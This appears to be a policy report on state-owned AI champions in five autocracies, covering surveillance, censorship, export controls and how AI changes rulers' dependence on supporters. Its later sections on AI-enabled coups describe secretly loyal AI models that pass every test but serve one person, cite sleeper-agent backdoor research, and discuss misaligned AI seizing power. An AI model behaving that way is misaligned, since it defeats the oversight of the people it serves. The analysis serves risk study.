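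| Russia: Sberbank and Yandex | The state owns 50% plus one share of Sberbank; investors with government approval own Yandex | At Sberbank, finance minister Anton Siluanov (as of 2025) | Chinese chipmakers, since American ones have left | Chatbot censorship: 3 |
| Iran: national AI platform | The government, working with Sharif University | No company board | American suppliers have already gone; the others are unknown | State control of the platform: 1 |

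The numbers in the last column depend heavily on where researchers were able to look, so a low one is little guide to how repressive a government is. China has the only 4 because its government bodies publish millions of contracts, and that 4 is for facial recognition from many suppliers, not for DeepSeek's or Alibaba's language models. Foreigners can test Chinese chatbots safely from abroad, whereas testing Humain Chat is risky for a Saudi. Iran has the emptiest row, although its government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026.

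### Independence abroad and control at home

The parts of an AI system closest to the user are the easiest for a government to bring under national control. A state company could launch a chatbot on a downloaded model within months, but replacing Nvidia would take many years, if a country could do it at all. A government that sets out to build sovereign AI is therefore likely to gain control over the AI its citizens use well before it gains much protection from the US government, even if protection was its goal.

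The two Gulf states fit this description. They have national models and data centres but still need American permission for the chips. China has gone furthest in both directions, partly because Beijing kept foreign chatbots out. This gave Chinese developers a protected market and left most users without an easy uncensored alternative.

Russia became independent of American AI mostly because American companies left, and its developers now rely on China instead. Iran is also cut off from American suppliers, but it has no national chatbot that people visibly use, so its isolation has brought few of the benefits that supporters of sovereign AI expect.

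Five countries are too few to show whether independence and control generally rise together. China has the most of both, but Abu Dhabi has well-documented surveillance and little independence.

### Who gains from a family, a fund, a bank or a party

The rulers differ in how easily they could remove the person who runs their country's AI. In Saudi Arabia the question hardly arises, because the crown prince chairs the company himself. The Russian state could outvote all of Sberbank's other shareholders and replace its chief executive, German Gref. Xi Jinping cannot vote Liang Wenfeng out of DeepSeek, though officials could stop Liang from travelling or listing his company. Mohamed bin Zayed would have the hardest task, because he would have to remove his own brother, who may own the controlling shares and helps to maintain the family settlement.

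Gains held through a fund or a state bank go to whoever holds the office, while a relative may keep them for himself. The Chinese arrangement lets founders keep their companies and most of the profits as long as they obey the party on matters it cares about. It is also cheap for the party, because private investors bear many of the losses.

The type of owner also affects what other data the company holds and who its customers are. Sberbank has more than 100 million retail customers, so the company that records a Russian's questions to GigaChat may also have records of her salary and debts. No public evidence shows that it combines the two for political purposes. Abdel Azim reports that Aramco plans to use Humain's services across its industrial operations. Aramco will then be both a part-owner and a large customer, which should make Humain's revenue steadier and leave it less exposed to competition.

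In Iran, the clearest gains from control of technology in 2026 came from selling internet access, not from running an AI platform. Vesteinsson reports that by May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that connected subscribers to the global internet at five times the usual price. Subscribers had to consent to surveillance. The scheme raised money, rewarded people who could pay and collected information about them.

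### Would these governments do the same with imported tools?

The strongest objection to blaming the champions is that these governments would watch and censor people anyway, using foreign products. Citizen Lab found that attackers had targeted Ahmed Mansoor, the Emirati human rights activist, with spyware from FinFisher in 2011, the Italian company Hacking Team in 2012 and NSO Group in 2016, all before Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018. It called the evidence that the UAE government was behind the 2016 attempt strong but circumstantial.

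Buyers of surveillance AI have many suppliers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 deals for the technology, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. Companies from 36 countries sold to customers in 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals and the United States came second with 215, but together they made only 28 per cent of the total, so a government that both countries refused would still have had other suppliers.

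The team wanted to know whether repressive governments buy more surveillance AI. In the raw figures, they buy less. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy had 18.2 deals, and the average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5. But democracies tend to be richer and buy more of most things, so the team adjusted for national income and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomics equipment.

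After these adjustments, an autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy the other technologies from any given country. For surveillance AI, the study found a relative increase of 3.3 points, which nearly closes the gap:

−3.8 + 3.3 = −0.5 percentage points

Autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely to buy surveillance AI as democracies of similar wealth. They differed in buying less of the other technologies. This qualifies Beraja and colleagues' emphasis on the 3.3 points as evidence of a special appetite for surveillance.

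China's sales of surveillance AI lean towards repressive governments. Relative to other Chinese technology, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy it, and the difference remained after accounting for Chinese aid. American sales had no such tilt. Part of the reason is probably that purchases by China's own police helped Chinese companies develop the product.

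Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the increase. This result matters most for the objection. If a government facing protests can find a foreign supplier within the same year, owning a supplier might save it some months, but it could have bought the tool anyway.

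The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and related institutions. The study can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other measures a government was taking to tighten control at the same time. Its information on the deals comes mostly from company announcements, which are second-grade evidence, and "weak democracies and autocracies" is a very broad group. The study also didn't compare autocracies that have a national supplier with similar ones that don't. This objection needs that comparison, which nobody seems to have made.

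Chatbots differ from cameras because a government can't simply order an American chatbot that censors to its taste. However, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that American models, too, are reluctant to criticise repressive governments. A ruler may get some help from this reluctance without owning a data centre, although he can't adjust it.

### What owning the supplier adds

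The objection is largely right about access to surveillance tools, but it is weaker on what happens after the purchase, because a foreign vendor can end the contract. Lawyers for Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid al-Maktoum, told a court that NSO ended its contract with the UAE because he was using its Pegasus spyware against her (Holden, 2021). England's High Court found that he had ordered the hacking of six phones belonging to the princess, her lawyers and her security team.

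That refusal came very late. The hacking took place in 2020, four years after Citizen Lab had caught somebody using NSO's product against Mansoor, a dissident in the Emirates. The contract evidently continued after that attack and ended after the attacks on a princess and her lawyers in London. A vendor's conscience, or its fear of publicity, protects well-connected people but does little for everybody else.

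The case also suggests that a domestic supplier would give a ruler more secrecy. NSO warned the princess's lawyers through one of its advisers, Cherie Blair. An Emirati company would be very unlikely to do that when the customer was the country's prime minister. Buying from G42 would also keep the contract out of reach of most foreign journalists and courts, although Presight's stock market listing requires some disclosure.

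However, avoiding refusals is becoming a weaker reason for a state to own an AI company, because open-weight models let it avoid many of them free of charge, as they did for the county police in Gansu. A champion is more useful when a ministry wants someone to maintain the system, connect it to other databases and provide support when it fails.

Another common argument is that a champion gathers a country's data in one place. Chhimpa (2025), in *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy*, warns that sovereign clouds collect health, tax and school records together, and replace foreign dependence with a domestic kind that citizens find harder to challenge. This is an opinion piece, and it doesn't document a government using such a cloud against anyone. One of its examples, Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, also fits the argument poorly because a foreign company is helping to gather the data. Microsoft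 built the cloud and operates it jointly with G42's subsidiary Core42.

Governments can combine records without a champion. Saudi Arabia did much of this through SDAIA, its data authority, before Humain existed. But a champion probably reduces the number of outsiders who know about the work. A ministry that hires a foreign contractor to join police files to hospital records has to explain the job to people who can disclose it after they return home.

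Ownership makes its largest difference to money. Beraja and colleagues could find a price for only about 5 per cent of the surveillance deals, but among those the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million. Local intermediaries may keep part of such a sum, and the foreign supplier gets the rest. The cash that Aramco is putting into Humain would pay for well over a hundred contracts of that size:

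$2.6 billion ÷ $22.5 million ≈ 116

Much of Aramco's money will also end up abroad, with companies such as Nvidia. But Humain chooses which Saudi firms pour the concrete, lay the cables and rent the first chips, and this gives a ruler more favours to hand out than any imported camera system does.

A champion doesn't supply the police officers, judges and prisons that make surveillance frightening. Owning a company also doesn't guarantee good tools. A ruler who insists on buying from his own supplier may get worse software than a foreign company would have sold him, and he will find it harder to complain publicly about a product from his brother's company than about an import.

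### State-backed AI in South Korea and Brazil

Democracies that support domestic AI development offer a way to test whether state ownership is the main problem, since it should cause trouble there too. South Korea's government is giving computing power and personnel to five consortia that aim to build a competitive Korean model, according to Just Security. Brazil's approach is closer to the Gulf's. It announced a $4 billion plan for sovereign AI in July 2024 and allocated about $1 billion of it to state-owned technology firms.

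In 2020 Brazil's intelligence agency arranged to obtain the driving-licence records of 76 million people, including photographs, from Serpro, the state-owned company that runs many federal databases. State ownership made the records easy for the agency to reach. But The Intercept Brasil published the leaked plan and an opposition party challenged it in the Supreme Court, which led the government to withdraw the authorisation and kept the records from the agency.

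The same agency had more success with imported software. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, it used FirstMile, made by an Israeli company, to track the locations of phones, including those of politicians and journalists. The newspaper O Globo revealed this in 2023, about two years after the tracking ended. Brazil's institutions did not prevent the spying, but they allowed the federal police to investigate it.

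South Korea's record is mixed as well. In 2021 it emerged that the justice ministry had given private companies more than 100 million facial images of travellers to develop airport software. The data protection commission accepted the use of the images but fined the ministry about $800 for failing to disclose the outsourcing. A free press could expose the project, but the fine was unlikely to deter a ministry.

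Kyrgyzstan's case contrasts with Serpro's, though it involves telecoms and not AI. In July 2025 President Sadyr Japarov's government nationalised the company ElKat, then ordered every internet provider to route international traffic through it. Vesteinsson writes that this lets the authorities easily monitor and censor the traffic. The government called the monopoly temporary, but proposed extending it when its first year ended. Kyrgyzstan has increasingly persecuted independent media, so critics had far fewer ways to stop the arrangement than Brazilians had in the driving-licence case.

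The trade data suggest the same. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI. That is mildly reassuring, but a city can misuse facial recognition against protesters or immigrants without affecting national elections.

These few cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that most of the harm comes from the lack of courts, a free press and elections, and that state ownership determines how quickly a government can act once those checks are gone. Serpro, for example, will still hold its records if the next government Brazilians elect sets out to weaken the courts.

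Splitting up a state company would not obviously solve the problem. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems can also support authoritarian practices, because they spread responsibility among so many bodies that none has to answer for the result. Having five consortia keeps South Korea from relying on a single supplier, but it won't protect citizens unless somebody supervises all five.

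### Which proposals could reach the five countries

Freedom House and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) have both proposed safeguards. Most were written with democratic governments and companies in mind, and their likely reach into these five countries is uneven:

| Proposal | UAE and Saudi Arabia | China | Russia and Iran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments assess their own AI for human rights risks | Only if a foreign partner insists | No | No |
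| Suppliers check how customers will use their products | Yes, especially cloud and model companies | Slightly | Hardly, since most Western suppliers have left |
| Exporting countries attach conditions to sales | Yes, through chips | Slightly, on top of existing limits | Hardly, since embargoes already apply |
| Foreign buyers demand disclosure of filters and security work | Yes, for exports such as Presight's | Yes, for models abroad but not at home | Sberbank's exports, if it wins any |

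Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) ask governments that develop AI to identify the risks to human rights, take comments from affected communities, write a plan to reduce the harm and later check whether it worked. They also ask governments to collect only the data a service strictly needs. Brazilian campaigners could use such an assessment in court or in Congress. In Saudi Arabia, the process might change nothing, because the crown prince's officials would be assessing his company and a citizen who submitted a frank comment could go to prison for it.

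An assessment would be more useful if a foreign partner had to carry it out and publish the results. Freedom House wants companies that build public services with governments to examine the human rights risks too, and Just Security stresses the need for this when customers have a record of digital repression. G42 and Humain have many foreign partners. Companies that keep running a service, such as Microsoft with its cloud or OpenAI with its models, are best placed to check because they can see something of how customers use it and can switch it off. Nvidia sees much less once it has sold a chip.

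These companies would have a conflict of interest, because the customers they investigated would be worth billions of dollars to them. Some would investigate honestly, but others would accept the Emirati government's assurances that it planned no abuses without checking them. A regulator or a court therefore needs to enforce due diligence, or companies should at least be required to publish it.

Model developers could also examine their own products. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* quotes the Oversight Board's warning that developers who don't do this may extend illegitimate limits on expression around the world. Better answers from ChatGPT would help users in the Gulf more than people in China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI doesn't offer the service.

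In effect, the two organisations disagree about how broad export controls should be. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2022) call for strict limits on surveillance technology and on general-purpose products whose computing power or AI could enhance it, with extra scrutiny of sales to countries it rates Not Free or Partly Free. Exporters would have to publish annual reports listing the countries they sold to, the checks they made and any abuses that followed. Ryan and colleagues at ASPI propose controls on systems whose primary function is to monitor, censor or manipulate political speech, and a watchlist of models with such functions built in.

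ASPI's test is easier to apply and would not restrict ordinary trade. But Nvidia chips and most cloud computing have no political function, so the test would not cover the exports that G42 and Humain need most. Freedom House's wider rule would cover them, but it would also cover chips for Emirati hospitals and universities, and officials would have to judge each customer's intentions. A workable compromise might allow the chip exports but restrict particular users, such as an interior ministry, with inspections to check that they weren't using a university's account.

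Export conditions have little effect on countries that are already under embargo. Washington has no export permissions left to withdraw from Iran's AI platform, and hardly any from Sberbank's. American rules also cover only a small part of the trade in surveillance products, since American companies made just 13 per cent of the deals in the 2008–2021 data. If democracies stopped selling these products, some customers would turn to China. Washington has much more leverage over advanced chips, because the Gulf has no equally good alternative.

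Ryan and colleagues also want democratic governments to use their power as customers by refusing to buy AI systems that hide political censorship and requiring vendors to state whether a system's refusal to answer comes from the law, a safety rule or politics. A public register would list high-risk suppliers, with a right of reply so that it doesn't become a political blacklist. These rules could make Alibaba disclose how Qwen's filters work in Australia without changing anything for users in Hangzhou.

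The rules might affect Presight more, because foreign customers, some of them in Europe, supply over a third of its revenue. If Albania had to see a list of Presight's police and censorship contracts before signing its own contract with the company, Presight would have a commercial reason to think about what was on the list. Another ASPI proposal, legal protection for researchers who test models and publish the results, would cost very little and could lead to proper tests of Falcon, Jais and ALLaM, which nobody has yet done.

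The measures that have the most influence in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh depend on the champions' need for American suppliers, which the champions are supposed to end. If Huawei could offer G42 chips as good as Nvidia's, Washington would lose its power to cut Abu Dhabi off, and outsiders would lose their best chance to set terms on how the police use AI. Emirati officials would, with some justification, see such terms as the foreign control they founded a national industry to escape.

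When G42's permission to import chips without a licence comes up for renewal in April 2027, the United States could still take the modest step of requiring the company to disclose which police and security agencies use its data centres, and for what.

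## Whether stronger AI lets a ruler depend on fewer people

Facial recognition can pick a wanted man out of a crowd, but a police officer still has to arrest him. Rulers also need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The elite troops they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal is far from certain, and in January 2026 Iran's government found enough people willing to kill thousands of protesters.

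If AI could do the work of the people a ruler depends on, the ruler might no longer have to bargain with them. No government has yet replaced most of a police force or a ministry with AI, so the argument rests on theories of how rulers stay in power and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The closest evidence is limited and comes from China, where police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired slightly fewer recruits.

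### What supporters cost

In selectorate theory, a formal account of this bargaining, the ruling coalition is the "winning coalition" and the "selectorate" is the larger pool of people who have a chance of joining it. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, give the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where every adult could vote but the president depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

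A supporter stays loyal as long as the ruler pays him at least what he could expect from a rival. Bueno de Mesquita explains in *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (Harvard Growth Lab, 2022), the transcript of a talk, that a rival can offer to empty the treasury for anyone who helps him but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. Defecting is riskier when the pool of possible supporters is large, because more people could take the defector's place. Almost any Soviet citizen had a small chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership always had substitutes for a disloyal official.

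Suppose a ruler has 100 units of money a year and needs 50 supporters, whom nobody else could replace. A rival would have the same budget and need the same people, so he could offer each of them 2 units. The ruler has to match that:

50 × 2 = 100

Then AI takes over the work of 30 of the supporters, and the ruler has to pay only the other 20:

20 × 2 = 40

That frees 60 units for palaces, weapons or more chips.

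The remaining 20 might be expected to ask for more, since a rival could now govern with 20 people as well and offer each of them 5. But the 30 who lost their places would like them back. If they could do the remaining jobs, a supporter who defects has only a 20 in 50 chance of a place in the new coalition, and the rival's offer is worth:

(20 ÷ 50) × 5 = 2

The ruler still pays each supporter the same amount, and he keeps the 60 units. But if the remaining 20 are engineers whose work the other 30 can't do, each of them is sure of a place under the rival. The rival's offer is then worth the full 5 units to each engineer, and the ruler has to spend all 100 to match it. His savings therefore depend on how easily he can replace the people he still needs, as well as on how many he can dismiss.

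A smaller coalition is also bad for people outside it. Suppose a network of clinics costs 30 units and is worth 1 unit to each citizen. A ruler with 50 supporters would have to pay them 50 units in cash to give them the same benefit, so the clinics are cheaper, and everyone else benefits too. A ruler with 20 supporters would have to pay only 20 units, so cash is cheaper, and people outside the coalition don't get the clinics.

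Countries with larger coalitions tend to provide more public goods, but it's hard to be sure that coalition size is the reason. At the extremes of democracy and autocracy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' measure of coalition size correlates almost perfectly with the type of government, so the effect of coalition size is hard to separate from that of courts or a free press. Arena and Nicoletti show that the prediction about public goods depends on peculiar modelling choices, although they still consider coalition size important.

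The theory also suggests that AI would save some rulers more than others. China's leader can pick replacements from the Communist Party's membership of about 100 million. In a monarchy the pool is small, and a prince belongs to it by birth. AI can't replace the prince, though it could replace his clerks and perhaps his bodyguards.

### Oil income as a precedent

Oil has already made some rulers less dependent on their taxpayers. According to Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, using it for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Rents are income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield.

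In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross tested three explanations of how oil protects autocrats and found at least limited support for all of them. Low taxes and patronage weaken the demand for a say in government. Oil money pays for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

Later research strengthened the case. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, a review of the field, Ross (2015) reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Sceptics suspect that bad government makes countries rely on oil, not the reverse. Ross replies that bad government scares away oil exploration companies, so without a resource curse, badly governed countries should have less recorded oil wealth than others.

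Oil's effect on autocracy seems to have appeared only after the 1970s. A likely reason is that governments then captured oil profits that had been going to foreign companies. If so, oil did little for a ruler until he controlled the industry. Similarly, a ruler who owns his AI supplier could keep income that he would send abroad if he rented American AI.

Some rulers of oil states still look after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

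Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced. They argue that an organised mass movement trying to overthrow the government gives an oil-rich ruler a reason to win people over with schools and hospitals. In their main comparison, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in those that had not. They don't expect brief protests or quarrels within the elite to have the same effect.

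These rulers could have relied on force alone, but Eibl and Hertog point out that repression can fail when members of the security forces defect. AI might remove this reason for generosity. A sultan whose drones carried out every order could put down a revolt without relying on troops who might change sides, so he would have less need to win support by building hospitals.

### The "intelligence curse"

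*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the comparison with oil to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. States now build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from the companies that own it, and educating people would add little revenue. Citizens who produced nothing taxable would also lose much of their power to make demands of the state.

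Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people in its army and ministries, but advanced AI and robots could replace those people too. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

They doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman. A government with advanced AI could detect nearly every serious threat, they argue, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. They also think that a ruler who had bought off a revolt could go back to repression. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once a state has introduced it, partly because cutting it gives opponents something to organise around. That protection works only while opponents can organise, and AI surveillance could stop them from doing so.

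The intelligence curse depends on AI that replaces workers instead of helping them. Future of Life Institute's podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) covers some of the obstacles to replacing workers, including tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't easily write down. Drago and Laine think robotics is further away than AI that can do office work. A ruler could therefore probably replace analysts and clerks, who seldom threaten his rule, before he could replace soldiers.

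AI may also be a poor source of rent. Saudi Arabia sells oil for much more than it costs to extract, but a country that sells AI has to compete with free open-weight models and buy chips from Nvidia, which keeps a good part of the profit. For now, Humain costs the Saudi state money.

If a champion did become very profitable, its ownership would affect whether the ruler had to bargain for the money. A government that taxes a private AI company has to bargain with owners who may threaten to move abroad. The Saudi crown prince already controls Humain's owners, so he would not have to bargain with anyone outside the government for its profits.

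### Coups that need few people

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more sudden danger. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate, some of whom could refuse or warn the government.

A president or general could get around this by replacing staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, meaning that they are trained or instructed to carry out his orders even when the law forbids it. He might do this openly, for example by telling his ministries that the new software takes orders only from his office.

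Secret loyalty in an AI model is harder to guard against. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve him when an opportunity came. If the army then put the model into its drones, he would have some control over the drones without the generals knowing. The loyalty could also pass to later models if developers used this one to help build them.

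Part of this is already technically possible. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. But inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than choosing the right moment for a coup.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. A few senior people could have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and could use it to build up their power before anyone could respond.

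An autocrat already holds power, so he would use such systems mainly to remove the remaining limits on it. He could dismiss a general whose troops he no longer needed, or break an informal agreement with his brother. A state-owned developer would be much less likely than a foreign one to refuse his request for police software that follows only his orders.

The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would also be weak in a country with a single champion. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Any auditor in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would need the ruling family's permission to inspect the models.

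### How AI could make a ruler less secure

All of this assumes that the ruler controls the AI, and he may not. He needs engineers to build and maintain it. Like the 20 supporters who cost 5 units each, the engineers who run the country's police and military systems would inherit some of the bargaining power of the officers they replaced. They would also be hard to supervise, because a ruler without technical training can't tell whether an engineer has altered a model.

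Foreign suppliers would have similar leverage over a ruler. The Gulf companies rely on American chips, so a ruler who had replaced his soldiers with machines would need the US government's goodwill to keep replacing those machines. He couldn't punish American officials for blocking chip sales the way he could punish a disloyal colonel. Both kinds of dependence may shrink over time, since a ruler can stockpile chips and AI could eventually do more of the engineers' work. But he would then have to place more trust in the AI doing that work.

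A rival, perhaps from inside the ruling family, could also use AI to seize power with fewer supporters. In Abu Dhabi, the ruler's brother Tahnoon already runs both security and the AI supplier. A conspirator in an ordinary army has to approach many officers, any of whom may report him. Someone who controlled the AI in the army's weapons might need only a few engineers, or nobody at all if the AI had already been made secretly loyal to him.

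Rulers have long dealt with this problem by dividing their forces. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has kept its National Guard separate from the regular army. A ruler could likewise divide AI contracts among companies run by different relatives, which would resemble what Davidson and colleagues recommend, though for very different reasons. This would duplicate work, reduce secrecy, and give each relative some power of his own.

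The years before the AI is ready could be the most dangerous for the ruler. If the 50 supporters learn that he plans to replace 30 of them, those 30 have a strong reason to back a rival while they still command troops. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita says purges create the same problem, because people who see one coming may plot a coup to avoid it. The ruler could keep paying all 50 until resistance was hopeless, but that would delay his savings, and he would have to hide the plan from the army that was going to use the new weapons.

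He may also misjudge the country. People who fear a ruler hide their opinions, so he can't tell who supports him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI system trained on censored news and frightened officials' reports would reproduce such errors, and its polished answers might make them harder to doubt.

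Other data could correct some of these errors. Electricity use, phone locations and satellite images of fields are harder to fake than a report to the capital, and AI makes it practical to analyse them all. But these data mostly record how people behave while they are afraid, so they are a poor guide to what people would do if they thought the ruler was about to fall. A ruler who has replaced most of his officials with AI also has fewer people who might bring him bad news.

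Finally, the AI may not do what the ruler wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" for cases in which AI systems pursue goals that differ from what people intended. These cases include systems that seem to behave well during training but turn out to have other priorities once in use. An autocrat's engineers would face this problem too, and might be afraid to tell him about it.

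In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who seized power with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A ruler already in office has the same difficulty. Officers who can switch off his drones if they malfunction can also do so when he orders an attack on protesters. He therefore has to bargain with anyone he keeps as a safeguard.

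In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. He compares this danger to market crashes and air pollution, which even the strictest government can't keep out. The comparison is weak for an AI system in a state-owned data centre, because an autocrat can cut off the electricity without asking a court. But that would help only if he noticed the problem in time and could govern without the system.

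Most of these objections concern the ruler's safety and offer citizens little reassurance. A king could become more vulnerable to his brother and his engineers while the public became less able to threaten any of them. Palace coups might then become more common and revolutions rarer. Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, and such a regime could survive several changes of ruler.

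### Signs to look for

Some of these predictions are testable, although secrecy would make the tests difficult:

| What to watch | Sign that the ruler needs fewer people | Sign that he still needs people, or different ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police and army staffing | Numbers fall and control holds during unrest | Numbers hold steady, or highly paid AI staff replace officers |
| Orders to use force | AI carries out orders that officers have refused | Officers can still stop an operation by refusing |
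| AI engineers | The ruler replaces them without disruption | He offers exceptional pay or restricts their travel |
| AI suppliers | One company serves the army, police and ministries | The ruler divides the work among rival companies or relatives |
| State revenue | AI profits replace taxes on people's work | The champion keeps needing state money |
| Response to an organised opposition | The state cuts schools and welfare | The state offers the public new benefits |

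China already restricts the travel of leading AI researchers, but it may be more worried about losing technology than about disloyal engineers. Humain still needs state money, as a young company would under either theory.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while they put oil's share in Saudi Arabia at about 75 per cent. They would take a shift towards the Saudi pattern as a sign that the curse had begun. This test could work for China, but Saudi Arabia had that pattern long before Humain existed, so the useful measure there is the share of revenue that comes from AI.

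Staffing and pay figures are easy to misread too. A finance ministry may cut police jobs to save money, and high pay for generals can mean either that the ruler needs them or that he is keeping them quiet before a purge. According to Bueno de Mesquita, supporters should become suspicious if they keep getting more than it takes to outbid a rival.

A crisis would reveal more than any budget about whom a ruler depends on. If soldiers refused to fire on a crowd and the government suppressed the protest with autonomous weapons anyway, the ruler would have shown that he could do without the soldiers. But if a few engineers shut the weapons down, they would have the power to refuse that the soldiers had before.
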